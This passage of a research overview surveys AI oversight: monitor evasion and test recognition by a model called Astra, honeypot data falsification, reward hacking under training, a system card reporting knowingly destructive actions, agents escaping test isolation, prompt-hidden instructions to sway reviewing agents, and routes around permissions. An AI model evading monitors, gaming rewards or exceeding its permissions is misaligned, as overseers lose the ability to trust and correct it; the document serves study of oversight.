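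Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to avoid detection. The researchers found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without much reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol, which is the company's main argument for releasing Astra. That argument depends partly on the kind of test that models increasingly recognise as tests.

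OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### What experts expect

Some of this decline was foreseeable. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". In May 2026, four months before Astra's release, Taylor and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, based on the literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities.

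They judged that existing oversight methods largely work well for current systems, but identified more than twenty ways these methods could degrade. In Taylor's personal view, overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad and find a hidden goal that the model is aware of, but problems the model isn't aware of are much harder to find. Overall, the report concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to take over. Astra's results fit that forecast, although results from one model at one company can't confirm it.

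The experts disagreed about whether developers will switch to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in internal states and writes little or nothing. Such a model could be more efficient, but overseers would lose one of their best sources of information. Astra has revived this dispute because it uses a looped transformer, which passes internal states through the same layers several times. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

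Experts also disagreed about honeypots, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one Apollo honeypot, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time. Bad behaviour in a honeypot is also hard to interpret if the model thought nothing was at stake. Honeypots are probably still useful for finding problems to investigate, but they are a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

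### Reading the activations

If models write down less of their reasoning, overseers will need to learn more from activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from cases with and without some feature, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The probe can then check new activations with little extra compute, because the model has already computed them.

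Companies have started using linear probes in some products, according to Taylor. More advanced methods, which try to find what a network represents without knowing in advance what to look for, remain experimental. Developers use them in audits before release, as Anthropic does when it measures evaluation awareness. But Taylor and colleagues don't consider them mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. OpenAI is still investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought.

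These methods can already reveal things that actions alone don't. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware of breaking the rules. An overseer who saw only the actions might have taken them for honest mistakes, which call for a different remedy.

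A probe detects only the feature that researchers trained it on. It may also stop working if further training changes how the network represents that feature, so Taylor recommends measuring such changes. If a developer uses a probe's output to train the model, the model may learn to avoid setting off the probe without changing its behaviour. The same applies to the chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they can check the result independently.

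Outside testers get only the access that a company grants them. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had to compare Astra's results with GPT-5.5's because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

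## Human review and approval of AI work

Tests and monitors can warn an overseer about a model, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept each piece of its work. In software, that usually means reviewing a pull request. These reviews leave good records, because services such as GitHub log who reviewed each change, what they wrote and when the change was merged.

### One change from submission to merge

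Suppose an agent changes how an online shop retries failed payments. It writes 60 lines of code in a few minutes and submits them with a clear description of the problem and the fix. The reviewer already has requests waiting from several other agents, so they are under pressure to hurry from the start.

To review the change properly, the reviewer has to know what the payment company does if a connection fails just after it has taken the money. A reviewer who doesn't know may rely on the agent's description. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled articles and Reddit threads in which developers discuss reviewing, so its evidence is opinion rather than measurement. Some developers say that AI-written code looks so polished that reviewers become less careful. Others say they find it hard to work out why the code is the way it is, since no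 person made the choices.

The reviewer might ask in a comment why the code waits 30 seconds before retrying. The agent can immediately give several plausible reasons, but if the original session has ended and nobody kept a record of it, the agent is only guessing why the delay was chosen.

Approving a code change takes one click, and the log may look the same whether the reviewer studied the change for an hour or glanced at it. Once the change is merged, other work starts to depend on it. If the change charges some customers twice, the company can withdraw the code quickly but still has to find and refund those customers.

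### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, reaching roughly double in the tenth month after the announcement.

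To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using the tools at different times. They compared each developer's output before and after starting, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose one developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests a month, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or a 25 percent increase.

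This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Developers' output was flat before they started using it, which supports the assumption. But the estimate would be too high if people tended to start using AI in the same month they began working harder for other reasons.

Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. He and colleagues estimate the total effect at 1.46 times by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare AI users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average increases of 14 and 18 percent, but neither was statistically significant. AI probably explains a good part of the doubling, but the share is uncertain.

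The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many requests per reviewer. The requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

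The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total tripled, so the number of such requests rose about ninefold.

The company kept up with the surge by putting fewer changes through careful review, which didn't get faster. Before the surge, nine in ten changes that received a human comment were merged within about 63 hours. At the peak this took 114 hours, and in 2026 it still took about 73.

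However, reviewers don't seem to have approved AI's work without scrutiny. Requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other requests of similar size in the same month.

The evidence about review is weaker than the evidence about output. It covers one company over time, with no similar company for comparison. Part of the fall in human review also came from a policy change, because late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

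### Reverts and the quality of the code

Developers can revert a change that causes trouble by opening another pull request that undoes it. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly as human review declined. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

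This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If the missing human reviews had let through many obvious faults, people would have had to withdraw a larger share of the changes.

But even if the share of changes that are reverted stays flat, the number of reverts rises as output grows. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose by 1.4 times, while their total pull requests rose by 1.8 times. Customers are affected by the number of faults rather than by their share of the company's changes.

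A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault and choose to undo the whole change. If the payment code charges one customer in 10,000 twice, months may pass before anyone complains, and a developer may then fix it with a new change instead of a revert. A security hole can stay open for years. He et al. had no records of service failures or reported bugs, and they say their measures also don't capture whether the code is becoming harder to maintain.

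Human reviewers may not have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewers may now catch them instead. In either case, the company would lose little by having people read fewer routine changes. The damage may also be too slow to have appeared by April 2026.

### Comments in open-source projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-assisted if it carried a trace of a coding tool, such as a note the tool adds when it saves work. By the end, 17 percent of pull requests did. Many tools leave no trace, so some of the remaining requests also contain AI-written code.

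Among merged changes that a person had reviewed, comments per thousand lines fell sharply.

| Pull requests | Comments per 1,000 lines | Share of the early-2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 3.96 | 100% |
| June 2026, with detected AI use | 1.44 | 36% |
| June 2026, without detected AI use | 1.82 | 46% |

Most of this decline came from longer changes. In Bodkin and colleagues' monthly totals, the average reviewed change had about 370 lines in early 2024. By June 2026, the average was about 770 lines for changes with detected AI use and 600 for those without. Comments per change fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1 in both groups.

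Comments are only a proxy for attention. A reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, or raise a problem in a chat that GitHub doesn't record. An AI reviewer may have already handled the small points that people used to mention. The line counts also include software-generated files, which few people would read closely.

The share of changes that people reviewed was much steadier, at about 80 percent for changes without detected AI use. It was typically 8 points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. So a few projects with very many pull requests may account for most of the gap.

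Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume and didn't check whether the accounts used AI. By mid-2026 the accounts produced 15 percent of merged changes, up from 5 percent. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20 percent in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the rate was still about 40 percent, so newer projects explain part of the drop.

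Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, more than half of the merged changes written by agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual rate for changes that people write. Bodkin and colleagues found no such improvement, as people reviewed about 71 percent of AI-assisted changes in both October 2025 and June 2026.

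The two analyses cover different projects and identify AI use differently. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a result can reverse depending on how researchers classify the developer who gave the agent its task. That developer was the only person who examined 40 percent of agent-written changes, and is badly placed to notice a mistake in their own request. Researchers who count the developer as a reviewer will conclude that people check most agents' work, but those who count the developer as the author will find that much of it gets no independent check.

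### Losing attention and skill

Reviewing also depends on skills that can weaken when a machine does most of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what it is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. For example, a developer who no longer writes payment code may forget the unusual cases in which it goes wrong, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch.

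Mitchell and colleagues also discuss approval fatigue, which can set in much sooner than skill loss. When an agent asks permission for many small actions, its user gradually stops paying attention to what they are approving. Unlike a lost skill, attention may return after a break.

The growing number of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company could reflect fatigue, but reviewers may also have had less to add once an AI reviewer had commented. To test this, the company could plant known errors in some changes and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also check whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest both methods, but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

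They also recommend asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgment, and grouping related actions so the user can judge them together. Staff would regularly do some of the work without AI, and nobody would approve work if they benefit from approving it. Some of this may be unpopular, since early evidence suggests people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, short studies and self-reports. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

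An experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) provides stronger evidence about learning. They had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly chose who could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the developers who had used AI scored 17 percent lower and weren't significantly faster at the original task. A difference in scores this large would occur only about 1 percent of the time if AI had no effect.

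Developers who had used AI scored an average of 0.738 standard deviations lower than those who hadn't. If scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user would score below about 77 percent of non-users. Shen and Tamkin concluded that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, all of which a reviewer needs.

The lowest scores came from people who chose to delegate the work to the AI, so this result may partly reflect what kind of person delegates. The experiment measured how well people learned something new. It didn't test whether experienced engineers lose existing skills, as Bainbridge's argument predicts. But people who supervise agents often work with unfamiliar code, and they may never learn it well enough to review it if an agent always does the work.

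These problems could be self-reinforcing. Drawing on developers' accounts, Agarwal and colleagues theorise that reviewers who skim learn less about the code and so do worse at the next review, though they haven't tested this. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that AI developers might also train models on tired users' approvals, which could favour smooth explanations over correct work.

### The case for ending human review

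One response is to stop having people read most code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge, and keeping a team aware of changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must take responsibility.

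Monperrus's best argument is that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance. People can't read carefully at the rate agents write, so they approve a change because it looks right and the tests pass. The company pays for this review and waits for it, then wrongly believes that somebody has checked the work. Large organisations already spent 10 to 15 percent of developers' time on review before agents became common. Monperrus also cites older research in which reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and rarely found deep errors in logic. Reverts stayed flat at the company in He and colleagues' study, which fits his view.

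Monperrus's evidence that agents would do better is much weaker. He ran no new experiment and relies heavily on agents' scores on SWE-bench, even though OpenAI found faulty tests in the benchmark's Verified version. SWE-bench also gives agents a description of each problem, while a reviewer has to find problems nobody has noticed.

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss mistakes it tends to make itself, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. He also acknowledges that someone could hide instructions in the code that persuade a reviewing agent to approve it, and that no defence against this is complete. Several reviewers can also miss the same mistake, as they did with the placeholder in Bun.

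The proposal also depends on people staying skilled enough to handle the exceptions. If they review only the riskiest changes, they lose the practice of reviewing routine ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Monperrus suggests pair programming and mentoring to keep people learning from one another. He also says agents can write an explanation of every change, but a team learns from an explanation only if somebody takes the time to understand it.

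### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that an approval is meaningless if the approver doesn't understand the work. They are mainly concerned with companies that use AI to build more capable AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

One proposal is the comprehension audit, which resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors would choose a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people would then be called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where they would have to explain the work without AI's help. At least one of them would have to be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

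The team must understand in depth the design, what the code does and how they reached their decisions, and be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts often can't. If the team can't show that they understand the work, the company must pause any release that depends on it until they can. Repeated failures lead to stricter measures, including withdrawing earlier releases.

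Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tests versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coworkers had reviewed every pull request. When an auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, the team leader says the software leaves that run out of the ranking. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

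Auditors need to examine only a sample. The table gives the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure, assuming auditors recognise every failure they see.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

The main advantage of these audits is testing understanding directly, without requiring anyone to read every line. A person who directed hundreds of agents could pass if they knew the design and how the important parts behave. The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more thoroughly.

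The audits' main weakness is that nobody has tried them. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time. They admit that if the pilot found no problems, it wouldn't be clear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

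Understanding the work also doesn't make it correct. In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after getting a strange result and reports only the second run. He can't justify leaving out the first, but he passes the audit because he can explain what he did and recognises the flaw when asked. The auditors recommend more careful analysis but don't stop the release. Because the audits cover only a small sample, they would also probably miss a single dangerous change.

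The two proposals are partly compatible, since an audit doesn't require anyone to have read each change before it was merged. They conflict when agents approve a low-risk change that nobody understands. Monperrus would merge it, while Bodkin and colleagues would stop any release that depends on it if an audit revealed that nobody understood it.

A company could test whether human review works better than review by agents alone by randomly assigning some low-risk changes to each. It would then have to track faults long enough to catch those that take time to appear, and test how well its staff still understood the code. The data from He and colleagues can't show which works better, because the company they studied didn't choose at random which changes people would review.

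## Checking by other models and by mechanical means

When agents produce more work than people can read, other models or mechanical means have to do part of the checking. Models can read as fast as the agents write and often know the subject, but they also make mistakes. Mechanical means, such as tests and permissions, work the same way however capable the agent is, but they cover only what somebody specified in advance.

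### How debate and critique work

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Most experiments compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an overseer who has to accept or reject one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. In earlier experiments, judges did worse in consultancies than in debates when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have tried to bring up.

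Suppose a model presents a 40-step calculation to show that a bridge is safe. The judge can't check all 40 steps, but the opposing model claims that step 17 is wrong. The first model then has to defend that step, perhaps by breaking it into smaller ones, until the two disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), debate could in theory let a judge limited to fairly quick calculations settle any question in a class called PSPACE, if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including many that seem to require an impossibly long time. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and one may build an argument so complicated that the other can't find the flaw.

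A simpler method is critique, in which one model proposes an answer and another says what is wrong with it, if anything. A judge may find a critique easier to assess than the whole answer because it identifies the step in question. A critique of that critique may be easier still to assess. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates.

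Working alone, the graduates got 66 percent of a set of school mathematics questions right. They got 83 percent when they could compare two other people's answers, and 91 percent when they could also see two critiques of those answers. Part of the gain came from having more attempts, since a majority vote among five separate answers was right on 82 percent of the questions.

The method did less for answers written by AI. On harder mathematics questions, the graduates scored 44 percent alone, 69 percent when they saw a model's answers, 70 percent when they also saw its critiques, and 66 percent with a further layer of critiques. Nearly all the improvement came from the answers. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, is far weaker than current ones, so a better critic might have helped more.

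### Elo scores for overseers

A checker's success probably depends on how far it lags behind the system it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having models play games in which a guard model oversees an opponent that tries to defeat it.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard's expected chance of winning is

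1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

If the two sides have equal ratings, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If the opponent is rated 400 points higher, the guard's chance is 1/11, so the opponent should win about 91 percent of the time.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two models' answers people prefer. In each game, it also has one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues propose that a model's game rating is flat at low general ability, rises in a straight line past some threshold, and eventually flattens again. A very weak model can't play at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. More ability also stops helping once a model plays as well as the game allows, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw.

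From the fitted ratings, Engels and colleagues predicted how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
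| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time. Random players almost never win the other games, so the much higher figure for Debate can't show that it is five times as effective as the alternatives.

These predictions allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose game ratings rise point for point with general ability, and guards have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability. Against an opponent 800 points stronger, a guard in a single stage is 400 points behind and wins 9 percent of the time. With four stages of 200 points each, every guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent of the time, so all four succeed 33 percent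 of the time.

Adding stages can also make oversight less likely to succeed. If guards have no advantage at equal ability, a single stage succeeds 9 percent of the time against an opponent 400 points stronger. If that gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 24 percent of the time, and both succeed 6 percent of the time.

These results are best treated as a model of the problem, because the games are simple, the opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to, and the calculation assumes that a failure at one stage doesn't make failure at the next more likely. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents beat the weakest guards only about half the time, so the 10 percent prediction seems to depend on extending the fitted lines to more capable systems than those tested.

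The study is more useful for comparing kinds of oversight. Oversight works better when the task favours the checker from the start and the checker gains more from extra ability than the system it checks does. In Debate, more capable models were better judges, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more than the guards, mainly because they produced more working backdoors, though they didn't get better at hiding them.

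### Debates with people and newer models

Newer experiments directly measure how a debate affects its judge's answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each side made three contributions of up to 100 words. The study included 507 people in five conditions, and the judges chose between two answers before and after reading.

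| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser's case | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | A debate | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A debate | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A debate | 85% | 79% |

Only the improvements for people reading debates and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they were a poor test of whether debate can make up for missing knowledge. The human readers were more like an overseer working outside their own field.

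The human result is encouraging but modest, since people still chose the wrong answer 42 percent of the time after a debate. Fewer than 50 percent of their initial answers were correct, so they would have improved somewhat even by changing their answers at random. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the group with one adviser about 80. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

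When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another didn't help further. The 28 percent of judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time. An overseer could accept confident verdicts more readily and send the rest to an expert.

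An overseer of technical work can usually see both the whole problem and the arguments about it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The solver defended its solution, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is what an overseer most needs. In one of the three pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was the critic and Opus 4.5 was the judge.

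In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairs aren't enough to establish a rule, but a company could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, so the company could save money by skipping the rest of the debate.

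### Training models against a critic

Developers can also use a critic in training, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was correct. They compared a version where the judge saw only the solution with one where a copy of the solver first wrote a critique. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

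Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic and 74.7 percent with one. It peaked at 77.3 percent when Kenton and colleagues used the true answers as rewards, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

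A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so keeping it from falling afterwards may matter more than the extra two points.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, much as shorter messages removed models' advantage over human debaters. But a critic may not be able to explain a complicated flaw in 150 words.

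### Forty-five scientists assess AI reviewers

In mathematics, researchers can see whether the judge was right, but for a scientific paper they have to ask experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models that could also read each paper's code and data files. A fully useful criticism had to be correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

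| Reviewer | Correct | Fully useful |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column is statistically significant, but the other two models' leads aren't. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine. This probably helped the models' averages, because they could leave out their weaker points.

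The models were good at work that people skip for lack of time. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and said checking code takes too long to do regularly.

The models were worst at judging what matters in a particular field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. Models also criticized papers for omitting things they actually included. Claude Opus 4.5 said an air-quality study had ignored a known bias, although the study included a procedure to correct it. An overseer who relied on these reviews would save a lot of reading but would still need to know the field to decide which criticisms to act on.

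Kim and colleagues also compared different reviewers' criticisms of the same paper. They paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another and counted how often both made the same point about the same part of the paper. This happened in 20.9 percent of pairs from two AI reviewers, 5.1 percent of pairs from an AI and a human, and 3.4 percent of pairs from two humans.

The study's design may explain some of this difference. All three models had the same instructions and could list only five points, so they may have all picked the most obvious ones. Even so, the result means that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person. Together, the three models raised only 46 percent of the criticisms that human reviewers made. The human reviewers also missed things. Of the AI criticisms, 26 percent matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82 percent of those were correct.

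### Shared blind spots

Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 errors. A model that misses 20 percent of errors will let 20 of them through. If a second model also misses 20 percent, independently of the first, only 4 will remain. But if both models miss the same errors, all 20 will remain, and in either case the overseer will see two approvals for every change that still contains an error.

Models often miss the same things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.

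A standard formula shows how this can happen. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their votes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. A correlation of about 0.39 reduces nine votes to 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three.

The effect is stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three models' forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Correlations among human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people's forecasts would be worth 1.9 to 2.5. At least one of the models, GPT-4o, is old, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites research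 that found models' errors become more similar as models become more capable.

Using a second checker from another company may not help much either, because the same paper found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models even repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge. Similar training text may explain this, but the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

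Mixing models can still help. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before giving their final answers. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in seven-judge panels of different models, but did not improve it in panels of copies of one model. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong one only 18 percent.

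A checker can also differ from the author in what it has access to. If a model writes code, a second copy that runs the code may find a fault that both copies would miss by reading it. To find out which errors a group of checkers shares, a company needs cases with known answers, which are hardest to get for judgment tasks.

### Tests, permissions and rollback

A permission system checks only whether an agent is allowed to take an action, not whether the action is wise, so it works even if the overseer doesn't understand the action. It can handle the millionth request as easily as the first. The agent's arguments can't change the result, although an agent could still persuade a person to widen its permissions. Other mechanical means have similar strengths, but each depends on somebody having set it up correctly.

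| Means | What it does | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and proof checkers | Reject work that fails a stated condition | The condition matches what people want | Whether the work is worth having |
| Permissions | Refuse actions that aren't allowed | The rules cover every route to the same result | Harmful use of allowed actions |
| Isolation | Cuts an agent off from other systems | The boundary has no gaps | Bad work that people later take out and use |
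| Logs | Record what an agent did | The record is complete and agents can't change it | Finding and understanding what matters |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier state | A good copy exists and someone notices in time | Effects outside the restored system |

Suppose a company lets an agent read its accounts and draft invoices, but not make payments. However clever the agent is, it can't pay anyone directly. It can still put the wrong amount in a draft, and a person may approve it. If another program automatically pays every invoice in the drafts folder, the agent can trigger payments by writing drafts, and the restriction gives the company false assurance.

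Isolation can fail in the same way, and in 2026 agents at several AI companies reached real systems from tests that were supposed to contain them. Capability gaps also affect these means at least somewhat, because a faster or more knowledgeable agent can try more ways around a boundary and needs only one that the overseer missed.

Rollback lets an overseer undo an agent's mistake after missing it, but it can also undo legitimate changes. If an agent corrupts an online shop's prices at noon and the company restores the previous night's database, it also loses the morning's orders and has to recover them separately.

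Mechanical checks can also protect a person's approval. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) describes software for research agents that ties an approval to one exact version of a study plan, so any later change to the plan voids the approval. The software also compares the planned runs with those that took place, and keeps failed runs in the total. In one check with four planned runs and two retries, the total stayed at four. A researcher who repeated a test and reported only the better result would leave a visible discrepancy. But the software can't determine whether the plan was scientifically sound.

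The checking software needs checking too. *CrossAudit* (2026) combines fixed checks with an AI auditor and issues a receipt for the exact version of the work they examined. Its developers warn that if teams copy the checking code into their own projects, they can run different versions of it without realising. The developers plan to record the software's version on each receipt but haven't yet. The system still relies on one person to read its records.

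*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that automatically tightens an agent's limits after harmful outcomes and relaxes them after safe ones. The method requires a safe default action and a way to observe the harm.

### What AI companies say they use

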